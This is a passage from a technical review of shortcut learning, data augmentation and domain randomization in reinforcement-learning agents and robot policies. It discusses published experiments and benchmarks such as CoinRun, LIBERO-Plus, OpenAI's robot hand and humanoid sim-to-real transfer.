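Yang and colleagues also removed the habit while leaving the correlation in place. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points of reward for each unnecessary one. In training, the answer-tag instruction still appeared on all the factual questions and no others, yet in tests the agent searched on only 0.0% of the DeepMath problems and 0.3% of the GSM8K problems that carried it. Unlike the ordinary reward, the penalty gave the agent a reason to avoid needless searches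 even when the instruction was present. A designer can use this approach without knowing the cue, but must suspect that the agent may be choosing its tools badly.

### A camera angle tied to an object's position

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, planted a cue in recorded robot demonstrations. They trained policies to imitate the recorded actions, without any reward. Such a policy doesn't act during training, so it gets no feedback when a cue would have led it to fail, and only the make-up of the dataset can weaken the cue's influence.

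Large robot datasets often combine many smaller ones that separate teams recorded with their own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on one such collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead picked up a can of cola, which was a task from a different part of the collection.

A controlled version of the experiment used LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. It had two sub-datasets, each with a different range of camera viewpoints and a different set of positions for the target object. The policies were then tested with the viewpoints swapped, so a policy that used the viewpoint to decide where to reach would reach for the wrong place.

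Xing and colleagues varied the diversity and disparity of the data. Diversity is the variation within each sub-dataset, such as the width of its viewpoint range or the number of object positions (one to five). Disparity is how far apart the two sub-datasets are, such as the distance between the centres of their viewpoint ranges. The researchers tested three kinds of policy, including π₀, a vision-language-action model (VLA) pretrained on large robot datasets.

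More diversity and less disparity both made the policies rely less on the viewpoint, and their success rate with swapped viewpoints rose from zero. The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one, so a policy can improve while its success rate is still zero. One policy that received images but no written instructions did not benefit from more object positions, probably because it had no other way to tell which object mattered.

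Xing and colleagues also analysed how strongly two sub-datasets link the object's position u to the viewpoint v. They measured the link by normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint gives no information about the position and 1 if each determines the other. For two sub-datasets of equal weight that share no positions and no viewpoints, it is

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

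where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of how varied a quantity is, and the subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. With one position and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With five equally likely positions in each and still one viewpoint, C is 2 · log₂ 5 ≈ 4.64 and the link falls to about 0.46.

The formula makes diversity look slightly better than it is. In both cases, a policy can still tell from the viewpoint exactly which sub-dataset a scene came from, and so which set of positions to expect. The measured link falls because a policy that has used the viewpoint now has to choose among five positions. The link disappears completely only if the two sub-datasets use the same viewpoints equally often.

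More variety can hurt if it introduces a new correlation. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success with swapped viewpoints dropped to zero. Each viewpoint now identified a single task, so the policy could rely less on the instruction.

They then tried two remedies on a real robot arm with two cameras. In the original data, each camera was used with only one object and its instruction. The shortcut score is a human rating of how much the policy did the task paired with the camera instead of the instructed one.

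| Training data for π₀ | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success with swapped cameras |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.6 | 20% |
| Original data plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Original data plus artificial images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the new demonstrations never showed either original object from the other camera. The viewpoint alone no longer determined the task, so the policy had to use the instruction, and it could then do so for the original objects as well. The artificial images, a form of image augmentation, broke the link directly by showing each recorded task from both viewpoints. The robot experiment was small, so the difference between the two remedies is less certain than their advantage over the original data.

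### How much decorrelation was enough

The experiments that varied the strength of a cue in steps give very different thresholds for ordinary training:

| Experiment | What the percentage counts | Too little | Enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | levels with a randomly placed coin | 0% | 2% for a large improvement |
| Cheese on a Dish | distinguishing levels | 0.1% | about 1% |
| Cheese in the Corner | distinguishing levels | 1% | about 10% |
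| Keys and Chests | distinguishing levels | 1% | about 10% |
| Answer-tag instruction | mathematics questions among those with the instruction | 20% | 30% |

The first four of these percentages are shares of all training levels, while the last is a share of only the questions that carry the cue. "Enough" also has different meanings, from a large improvement in CoinRun to the answer tags no longer having a measurable effect. Some levels that count towards a percentage teach the agent nothing. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels meant to be distinguishing.

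The experiments also differ in how much reward the agent loses by following the cue. A mouse that goes to the wrong dish ends the episode with no reward. A mouse that collects spare keys may only open its chests later. Rewards in these worlds lose 0.1% of their value per step, so a detour of 50 steps reduces the rewards that follow by about 5%. If a habit loses 5% of the return in each distinguishing level, it takes 20 times as many of those levels to lower the average return as much as a habit that loses 100%. An unnecessary web search reduces the reward even less if the agent still answers correctly, which may partly explain why the answer-tag instruction had to appear on so many mathematics questions.

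Lost reward can't explain the gap between Cheese on a Dish and Cheese in the Corner, because a mouse that stays in an empty corner also gets nothing. The gap may come from what the mouse learns in the ordinary levels. In Cheese on a Dish, the dish and the cheese move around together, so the mouse learns to reach any part of the maze and then only has to switch from the dish to the cheese. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the same corner in every ordinary level, so the mouse has to learn to reach the rest of the maze from the distinguishing levels alone. An agent may need few distinguishing levels in CoinRun because running to the right already takes it close to many of the displaced coins, and a short detour earns the reward.

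A threshold also depends on the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed it without changing the task, by marking the dish in more grids, by training for longer and by replaying levels with high regret. A designer who can vary the suspected cue is therefore safer sampling it independently of the goal in every level than aiming for any of these percentages.

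## Benchmarks that change the scene at test time

In most tests of generalization, researchers train an agent in one set of scenes and then, without further training, measure how well it does the same task with new levels, colours, backgrounds, lighting or camera positions. They plant no cue, so they don't have to guess beforehand what the agent might be relying on. These benchmarks therefore cover far more methods and far larger models than the planted-cue experiments, but they measure how much of its performance an agent keeps when the scene changes, not whether it follows a particular cue.

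### New levels in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, an early and influential benchmark of this kind. A program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on and test it on others. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, which in practice came to about two million levels.

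The scores below are averages of five runs and appear to be percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network: training / unseen levels | Larger network: training / unseen levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 / 70.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
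| unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of the unseen ones. With 4,000 training levels, the larger network did almost as well on unseen levels as on training levels, while the smaller one still scored 12 points lower on unseen levels. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game that showed the agent only its immediate surroundings, the score on unseen mazes was 87.5 after training on 16,000 mazes and matched the score on training mazes only at about 128,000.

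Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the number of levels at 500 and tried image augmentation, covering parts of each picture with randomly coloured rectangles. This raised the score on unseen levels, as did two standard remedies for overfitting, batch normalization and a penalty on large weights. Combining all three worked only slightly better than using one, so they suspected that the methods address much the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of the three. One version sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, which probably makes it harder to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

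### New colours and moving backgrounds

Much of the later work uses the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks such as walking or balancing a pole on a cart. Its standard version looks the same in training and testing. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) varied the graphics and concluded that recent advances in learning from images did not work well across a wide range of conditions, but that augmentation looked promising. *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) added visual distractions at several levels of difficulty, on the grounds that the original suite was a poor guide to how robots learn from real cameras.

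The DMControl Generalization Benchmark comes from *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020). Agents train in one fixed scene. Two of its four test sets randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body, and the other two replace the background with natural videos. Each kind of change has an easy and a hard version.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues compared ten methods on five of its tasks. The table shows their results averaged over the tasks, where the highest possible return is 1,000. T2RD, their own method, separates task-relevant features from the rest.

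| Method | Main defence | Colours, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrQ | small random shifts | 603 | 578 | 129 |
| SVEA | overlaid photographs, clean target | 889 | 848 | 470 |
| PIE-G | encoder pretrained on photographs | 896 | 835 | 680 |
| SGQN | learned mask over irrelevant pixels | 845 | 897 | 748 |
| T2RD | separated features, two augmentations | 924 | 900 | 703 |

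DrQ's small shifts don't change colours, so its collapse on the hard videos is unsurprising. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that this benchmark requires stronger transformations, such as random convolution and overlay.

T2RD had the best result in nine of the 15 combinations of task and test set, but SGQN had a higher average on the hard videos, mainly because it did much better at walking and at catching a ball in a cup. The comparison favours T2RD because it trained with a mixture of random convolution and overlay. When Wang and colleagues gave SVEA the same mixture, its return on the hard videos rose from 335 to 650 in one task and from 393 to 592 in another. T2RD scored 833 and 725 in those tasks, so the mixture alone closed about 60% of the gap.

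The choice of transformation mattered most when the background changed. With random convolution, SVEA averaged 895 on new colours and 687 on the easy videos. With overlay, it averaged 889 and 848. Convolution only recolours a plain background, whereas an overlaid photograph adds shapes to it.

Rankings may not carry over to other benchmarks. In *DeGuV*, Pham, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks and tested it under three levels of change in texture, colour and brightness. At the hardest level, SGQN kept 31% of its training return, SVEA kept 24%, and their own method, DeGuV, kept 80%. DeGuV uses a depth camera to decide which parts of the colour image to hide, and repainting a wall does not change its distance from the camera, so DeGuV's advantage comes partly from an extra sensor.

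The share of performance kept can also make a weak agent look better than it is. At the easiest level, a method called CURL kept 89% of its training return and DeGuV kept 87%, although CURL's average return over all the conditions was about half of DeGuV's.

### Robot policies on LIBERO-Plus

VLAs start from networks pretrained on large collections of images and text, so a new tablecloth might affect them less. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LIBERO-Plus* by altering the tasks of LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark, in seven ways to produce 10,030 tasks.

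The table shows results for one model, a version of OpenVLA-OFT that succeeds in 97.6% of the original tasks. Fei and colleagues tested it before and after further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations from altered scenes.

| What changed | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera position or angle | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Starting pose of the robot | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
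| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background textures | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Noise in the image | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All altered tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The further training helped most with camera changes. Success with new starting poses rose by 8.6 points, but at 30.3% it was still by far the lowest score. The same automated process produced the demonstrations and the test tasks, so the results show the benefit of training on the kinds of change that appear in the test. They give little evidence about kinds of change left out of training.

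Good scores under new lighting depended partly on a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. When the lighting changed, success rates fell far more for models without a wrist camera. A model can therefore tolerate new lighting because its wrist camera is less affected, even if it hasn't learned to ignore lighting changes in the main camera's images.

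Scores have risen quickly since. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% across all seven kinds of change for π₀.₅, a newer VLA. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a model fine-tuned on the ordinary demonstrations, without the altered scenes, though it says the gains came mainly under changes to the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions and image noise.

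### What reinforcement learning adds by itself

Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, but developers increasingly add a stage of reinforcement learning, called post-training. To test how this stage affects generalization, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA to pick up an object and place it in a receptacle, either with PPO or by imitating 16,000 demonstrations. Both kinds of training varied the table's appearance, the object and the starting positions.

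PPO did much better than imitation when objects started in new positions or moved during the attempt, and moderately better with unfamiliar objects. With new tables, unfamiliar textures and image noise, it did about as well as imitation. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method added to the visual robustness that the 16 training tables had already produced. Trial and error doesn't change how the scene looks, but it does take the arm to new positions, where it can learn to recover from mistakes.

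This compares PPO with imitation rather than with the same model before PPO. The distinction matters when interpreting the next experiment, in which PPO without any augmentation greatly improved success in altered scenes.

### Altering the critic's pictures but not the actor's

Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, studied where in post-training to use augmented images. They took two vision-language-action models (VLAs), π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.5, that had each already learned ten tabletop tasks from demonstrations, and trained each with PPO for up to 300 rounds of 512 episodes.

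The robot acted on clean pictures in both training and tests. Altered pictures were used only in the learning updates, in one of two forms. Overlay blended the camera image equally with a random photograph. Shift moved the camera image by up to 10 pixels out of 224. In the critic-only version, the actor trained on clean pictures and the critic on both clean and altered ones, weighted equally as in SVEA.

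Grooten and Vanschoren ran their tests on 1,662 LIBERO-Plus tasks, which cover five kinds of visual change. The last column is the unweighted average of the five success rates. These percentages are not comparable with the LIBERO-Plus totals above, which include other tasks and all seven kinds of change.

| Model and post-training | Original tasks | Background | Light | Layout | Camera | Noise | Average of the five |
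| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π₀.₅, before PPO | 78.8 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| π₀.₅, PPO | 93.2 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 | 73.9 |
| π₀.₅, critic-only overlay | 98.0 | 95.8 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 55.1 | 67.8 | 81.7 |
| π₀.₅, critic-only shift | 95.8 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 78.9 |
| GR00T, before PPO | 42.0 | 41.2 | 31.5 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 27.0 |
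| GR00T, PPO | 95.4 | 90.4 | 87.7 | 62.3 | 39.4 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
| GR00T, critic-only overlay | 97.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 61.6 | 34.0 | 59.3 | 66.0 |
| GR00T, critic-only shift | 96.4 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 76.0 |

PPO alone accounts for most of the improvement over the starting models. Much of that improvement is in general skill, since both models still failed many of the original tasks when PPO began. Average success in altered scenes, as a share of success on the original tasks, rose only from 72% to 79% for π₀.₅ and from 64% to 69% for GR00T. This fits reasonably well with what Liu and colleagues found, though π₀.₅ improved far more under new camera positions and image noise than it did in general skill.

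Altering the actor's pictures severely reduced success on the original tasks. When both actor and critic received overlaid pictures, success fell to 0.8% for π₀.₅ and 0.2% for GR00T. When only the actor received them, success was 11.0% for π₀.₅ and zero for GR00T after 100 rounds, when Grooten and Vanschoren stopped those runs.

Their explanation is that an actor given altered pictures produces too many bad actions, so PPO clips a large share of its updates. In their training records, the policy changed a lot in each update while the reward did not rise, which fits this explanation. The cause may well be the mismatch Raileanu and colleagues described for PPO, which makes the ratio of new to old action probabilities wrong before any learning has happened.

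Grooten and Vanschoren contrast the collapse with SADA, which made small convolutional networks more robust by training the actor on altered pictures too. They attribute the difference to the kind of model, but the algorithm also changed, since SADA's actor loss doesn't use PPO's ratio. PPO can't be the whole explanation either, because naive augmentation with a well-chosen transformation beat plain PPO on average in the video games that Raileanu and colleagues tested. Training a VLA with SADA's loss, or with DrAC's separate penalty, would help to tell these explanations apart. Until then, the result is a good reason to keep altered pictures out of a VLA's PPO ratio, but a weaker reason to keep them away from its actor altogether.

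### Why the critic-only version might help

In SVEA, the altered pictures improve an encoder that the actor shares. That route was closed here, because Grooten and Vanschoren froze the vision-language part of each model. They argue that the benefit reaches the actor through the advantage, which PPO builds up from the critic's errors:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

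Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later errors count. If the critic gives a scene the same value with and without a photograph overlaid on it, its estimates should depend less on irrelevant detail, and the actor should get more accurate credit for its actions.

This explains how π₀.₅ could also improve on the original tasks. It explains less well why the largest gain came under image noise, since the actor never trained on noisy images. Grooten and Vanschoren did not test the mechanism separately, for instance by measuring whether the advantage estimates became more accurate.

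They also conclude that each augmentation helps most with the change it resembles. Overlay, which disturbs appearance, helped most under image noise on both models. Shift, which disturbs framing, helped most under new camera positions and layouts on GR00T. The pattern doesn't fully hold on π₀.₅, where shift gained more under noise (13.7 points) than under new camera positions (12.0). They advise choosing the augmentation that resembles the change the model handles worst, which requires knowing that weakness in advance.

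Applying both overlay and shift to the same image averaged 75.9% for π₀.₅ and 69.0% for GR00T, which was worse than the better of the two alone. Wang and colleagues found a mixture helpful, but they picked one transformation for each batch instead of stacking two, and used random convolution rather than a larger shift.

### How far to trust a single training run

Grooten and Vanschoren trained each configuration once, with one random seed. To estimate the noise, they evaluated the same trained model twice and found differences of 0.06 points for π₀.₅ and 1.77 for GR00T. These differences reflect only the noise in testing, and a second training run might produce a quite different policy.

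They point out that all five overlay strengths they tried on π₀.₅, from 10% to 90% photograph, did better than no augmentation, with averages between 76.6% and 81.7%. This is some reassurance, but all five comparisons use the same unaugmented run, so they would all look good if that run was unlucky. The timing is also a reason for caution, because under new camera positions and image noise, the unaugmented model was ahead by as much as 12 points after 200 rounds, and the augmented one overtook it only in the last quarter of training.

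The evidence for the collapse is much stronger than for the gains, because the collapse occurred in all four runs that altered the actor's images and removed almost all of the original skill. The gains of 7.8 and 10.0 points are promising but need to be replicated.

### Tolerating a change and ignoring a cue

These scores don't show whether an agent ignores an available cue. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues put the coin at the far right of every level in both training and testing, so an agent that just runs to the end wall can score 98% on unseen levels. Training on more levels of this kind closes the gap between training and test scores without giving the agent any reason to prefer the coin to the wall.

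The benchmarks with new colours and backgrounds have a similar limit. Their training scene is usually fixed, so its background is no more associated with success than with failure. When a test replaces that background, a high return shows that the agent can still find the information it needs, but not what it would have done if, for example, a green floor had marked the rewarding places throughout training. Low returns are ambiguous too. A walker trained with DrQ may fall over in front of a video because it had been using the old background to judge its position, or because the network can no longer pick out the walker's legs.

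A model can even score well because it follows a cue. OpenVLA-OFT did fairly well on LIBERO-Plus when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. When they removed the instructions altogether, its success barely changed on one of the four groups of tasks. They then kept the scene but named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the original object. The model could identify the original task from the scene and ignore the instructions, so rewording them did no harm.

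Naming a different target in the instruction distinguishes models that follow the instruction from models that follow the scene, because the two now lead to different objects. Similarly, Fei and colleagues split the layout changes into two kinds, extra objects on the table and a moved target. Several models coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target had moved, which suggests that they relied on its usual place. The published layout score combines both kinds of change, so a model can raise its score by getting better at ignoring clutter while still reaching for the old position.

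## Robots and language-model agents trained with randomization

When a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot, many conditions change at once, including some that nobody thought to simulate. This makes real robots a demanding test of randomization. The results are harder to interpret than those of a planted-cue experiment, because engineers usually combine randomization with better simulators, larger networks and more training, and because real robots break too easily to run thousands of trials.

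### OpenAI's robot hand

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. Once the block is within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, a new target appears. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets.

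The system has two separate networks. The policy, trained with PPO, receives the positions of the fingertips and the block rather than images. Either a motion-capture system tracks the block, or a second network estimates its position and orientation from three cameras. The second network was trained on rendered images with supervised learning.

In simulation, Andrychowicz and colleagues varied:

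- physics, once per episode: the block's size (by up to 5%), masses (0.5 to 1.5 times the default), friction (0.7 to 1.3 times), joint damping (0.3 to 3 times), motor strength, joint limits and gravity
- effects missing from the basic simulator: slack in the joints, delayed and noisy motor commands, lost motion-capture markers and small random pushes on the block
- noise in the policy's measurements
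- appearance, for the vision network: lights, materials, camera positions, contrast and pixel noise

The simulated robot could be any colour, but the hue of the block's faces stayed within 1% of the measured value. This was probably deliberate, because the network needs the faces' different colours to estimate which way the block is turned.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also withheld some signals from the policy, including readings from the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips. These readings change with temperature and air pressure as well as with contact, which makes them hard to simulate. Withholding them prevented the policy from learning to depend on simulated versions of them.

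To measure the effect of randomization, they trained one policy with all of it and four with some or all of it removed, then ran each policy ten times on the real hand. Motion capture tracked the block in every trial.

| Training simulator | Mean targets reached | Median | Worst and best trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything varied | 18.8 | 13 | 1 and 50 |
| No measurement noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 1 and 45 |
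| No physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 | 1 and 7 |
| No added effects | 3.5 | 2 | 0 and 16 |
| None of these | 1.1 | 0 | 0 and 6 |

The researchers alternated between the policies so that wear on the hand would affect all of them. Ten trials are enough to show that varying the physics helps, but not that adding measurement noise does. Motion capture is very precise, so a policy that uses it has little noise to cope with. When the less precise cameras tracked the block, leaving the noise out of training reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

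The experiment removed whole groups of settings, so it can't show whether the policy had come to depend on a fixed friction, a fixed mass or something else in the group. Real joints have slack and real commands arrive late, so removing these effects made the simulator less realistic as well as less varied.

Randomization made training much slower. The policy needed about three years of simulated experience to learn the task without randomization, and about 100 years to reach the same performance in the fully randomized simulator. On 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, this increased the training time from 1.5 hours to 50 hours.

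Even then, the policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the real hand. With an eight-sided prism instead of a block, the medians were 30 and 5. With a ball, the hand managed only a few turns in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not varied any of the settings for rolling. Objects also sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have.

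### From the block to the Rubik's Cube

A year later, Akkaya and colleagues tested the 2018 policy on the robot hand again, and its mean fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. Both the hardware and the simulation had changed, and the manually chosen randomization ranges evidently hadn't prepared the policy for the altered hand.

"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" compared randomization ranges chosen by hand with ranges that widen automatically as the agent succeeds, using a block and a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, a standard program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves. Each result is the mean of ten trials on the real hand.

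| Ranges | Training | Block: targets reached | Cube: moves completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by hand | about two weeks | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatic | about two weeks | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Automatic | much longer, with more computation | 32.0 | 26.8 |

The two-week runs used the same network and amount of computation, so they give a fair comparison of the two ways of setting ranges. The longest run doesn't isolate the effect of wider ranges, because its policy also had far more training. Across snapshots from the two-week run on the block, the real hand's mean rose from 1.4 to 3.2 and then 13.3 targets as the ranges widened, but each later snapshot had also trained for longer.

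Solving a thoroughly scrambled cube took 43 moves, and the best policy completed them in two of the ten trials. It used sensors inside the cube to measure how far each face had turned. When cameras had to supply that information too, the mean fell to 12.8 moves per trial, and no trial reached 43.

Training for the cube used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Randomization accounts for only part of this total, which also includes changes to the simulator, the network and the algorithm along the way. A side experiment on the block shows more clearly how randomization affects training time. Runs with fixed randomization ranges learned more slowly the wider the ranges were, and a run with gradually widening ranges learned faster than all of them.

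This project's clearest evidence concerns appearance. Akkaya and colleagues trained the cube's vision network with and without randomized rendering, then measured its errors on simulated and real images. They report the best of three training runs for each setup.

| Training images | Orientation error, simulated / real | Position error, simulated / real | Top-face angle error, simulated / real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
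| Randomized | 6.5° / 7.8° | 2.6 / 6.5 mm | 12.0° / 15.9° |
| Not randomized | 4.0° / 128.8° | 3.0 / 69.4 mm | 8.6° / 85.3° |

If every orientation is equally likely, a random guess is wrong by about 126° on average, and a random guess at the angle of one face is wrong by 90°. The network trained without randomization therefore estimated the real cube's orientation no better than a random guess would, although it was more accurate than the randomized network in simulation. It must have depended on something in the rendered images that real images lack. The experiment doesn't identify what, because it switched off all the visual randomization together.

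### What the policy kept in memory

Peng and colleagues' experiments with a puck-pushing arm did not show whether a policy with memory infers the physics or moves in a way that tolerates any physics. Akkaya and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of flipping the cube over. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which eventually took about four seconds each. After the tenth flip, they erased the policy's memory and changed nothing else. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. When they instead resampled the physics mid-trial, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often.

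The cube's awkward starting positions caused part of the initial delay, but they can't explain the delay after the memory was erased. Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether a property of the cube was above or below average. It was right more than 80% of the time about the cube's size but only 50% to 60% of the time about its mass, where guessing would give 50%. The policy had apparently inferred the cube's size and learned to work without much information about its mass.

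A policy with memory also did better on the real hand. In the 2018 block experiments, it reached a median of 13 targets, while a policy without memory reached 3.5 when its critic had memory and 3 when its critic did not. These trials took place at different times, so changes in the hand may account for some of the difference. In a simulator with no randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally well, which suggests that memory helped because the physics varied.

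### A walking robot that did without randomized physics

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*. They used PPO to train the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in a simulator with fixed physics. The robot then walked, trotted and paced (moved both legs on one side together) in the real world with no further training. Another group's earlier policies for similar gaits on the same robot had failed to transfer directly.

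Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors were soft. The motors follow the rule

torque = k · (target angle − actual angle) − damping · (joint speed)

where k is the stiffness. They used k = 40, while the earlier project had used 220. Suppose a foot touches the ground slightly early and pushes a joint 0.1 radians away from its target. With k = 40, the first term adds a torque of 4 newton-metres, and the leg gives a little. With k = 160, it adds 16, so a small error in the simulated timing of a footstep has four times the effect.

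The researchers then deliberately made each design worse and tested whether randomization could compensate. The randomization varied mass by 20%, rotational inertia by 50%, motor stiffness by up to 20 units and delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The middle columns show how much disturbance the policies survived in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
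| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacing, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | success |
| Pacing, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failure |
| The same, with randomization | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failure |
| Trotting, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | success |
| Trotting, stiff motors (k = 160) | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failure |
| The same, with randomization | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failure |

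Randomization improved tolerance of delay, which was under four milliseconds on the real robot, but most other results were no better or worse. The policies without a velocity estimate kept falling sideways because they couldn't detect how fast they were drifting. Adding sideways pushes to the training didn't help, because variation can't supply missing information that a policy needs.

Randomizing the original, successful design reduced its top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. But randomization helped when it matched a real problem. Policies trained without it failed when Xie and colleagues added more than 17 milliseconds of delay, while a policy trained with random delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked with a delay of 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot.

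These results are consistent with those from the hand. The Laikago's manufacturer had measured its body mass to within about 5%, and in simulation the pacing policy could carry an extra load of up to twice the body mass. The policy could therefore tolerate the simulator's errors without randomization. The hand has flexible tendons, slack and many brief contacts with a loose object, so the simulator's errors were probably larger than a policy trained without randomization could tolerate. Designers can check a policy's tolerance before training with randomization by changing one simulator setting at a time and finding where the policy fails.

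The Laikago experiment also says little about visual cues, because its policy never received an image.

### Humanoids trained on simulated images

Several humanoid robots from 2025 and 2026 act on camera images after training in simulation. In *VIRAL* (2025), a Unitree G1 robot walked between tables, putting down and picking up objects, for up to 54 cycles in a row. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025), a humanoid learned to open doors.

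Both projects begin with the same two stages. First, reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy that receives exact information from the simulator, such as object positions. A second policy, the student, then learns to imitate the teacher from images. In the door-opening project, the student acts in the simulator while the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student reaches. That project then adds a third stage, in which the student trains further by reinforcement learning.

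While the student is copying the teacher, the teacher's actions, not reward, correct how it uses images. Suppose every simulated door handle is silver. The teacher knows where the handle is, so its actions are right whatever the colour, but the student can match them by reaching for anything silver. If the colour varies independently of the handle's position, the silver patch is sometimes elsewhere, and a student that reaches for it no longer matches the teacher. The teacher's actions correct the student much as labels correct an object detector. In the third stage of the door-opening project, the student learns directly from reward, but the colour still has to vary, because if every handle is silver, reaching for silver earns as much reward as reaching for the handle.

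A run of 54 cycles is strong evidence that the whole method works on that robot. It can't show which variation removed which cue, because *VIRAL* varied lighting, materials, cameras, image quality and sensor delays together, and also adjusted the simulated hands and cameras to match the real ones. Separating these effects requires ablations, in which researchers leave out one component at a time.

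*VLK* (2026) includes a small ablation of this kind for a humanoid policy trained on rendered images. In the test, the humanoid had to walk through a simulated laboratory while the lighting and camera varied.

| Randomized during training | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 41% |
| Camera only | 48% |
| Lighting only | 87% |
| Both | 90% |

Lighting accounts for nearly all of the benefit. *VLK* presents the result as evidence that visual variation matters for transfer to the real robot. Because the test ran in simulation and varied the same two things as the training, the result is better evidence that a policy learns to tolerate the changes it was trained on.

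### Copying the faults of a depth camera

Sun, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Now You See That*, trained a humanoid robot to climb stairs and platforms and step over gaps using a depth camera, which records the distance to each point instead of its colour. They also used a teacher, which received 693 exact measurements of ground height, and a student, which received depth images of 24 by 32 pixels.

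Instead of varying the images arbitrarily, they imitated the ways in which real depth cameras go wrong. Such a camera compares the views from two lenses and leaves a hole where it can't match them, for instance at the edge of a step. The simulator copies this by rendering both views. It calculates where each point in the left view should appear in the right one:

position in right view = position in left view − (focal length · distance between lenses) / depth

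The program sets the pixel to zero if the depths at those two places differ by more than a threshold, which it draws at random between 5% and 20% of the depth. Other steps add noise that changes with distance, smooth patches of interference, slight distortions, scaling errors and dead pixels. The student acts on these altered images, as in domain randomization. A penalty also pushes its encoder to produce the same features for the clean and altered images, as in some kinds of augmentation.

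For the ablations, Sun and colleagues trained another network to make simulated depth images resemble those from the real camera, and tested every policy on the resulting images. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| Training images | Success |
| --- | --- |
| All alterations | 98.9% |
| Without distortions | 96.9% |
| Without patches of interference | 96.2% |
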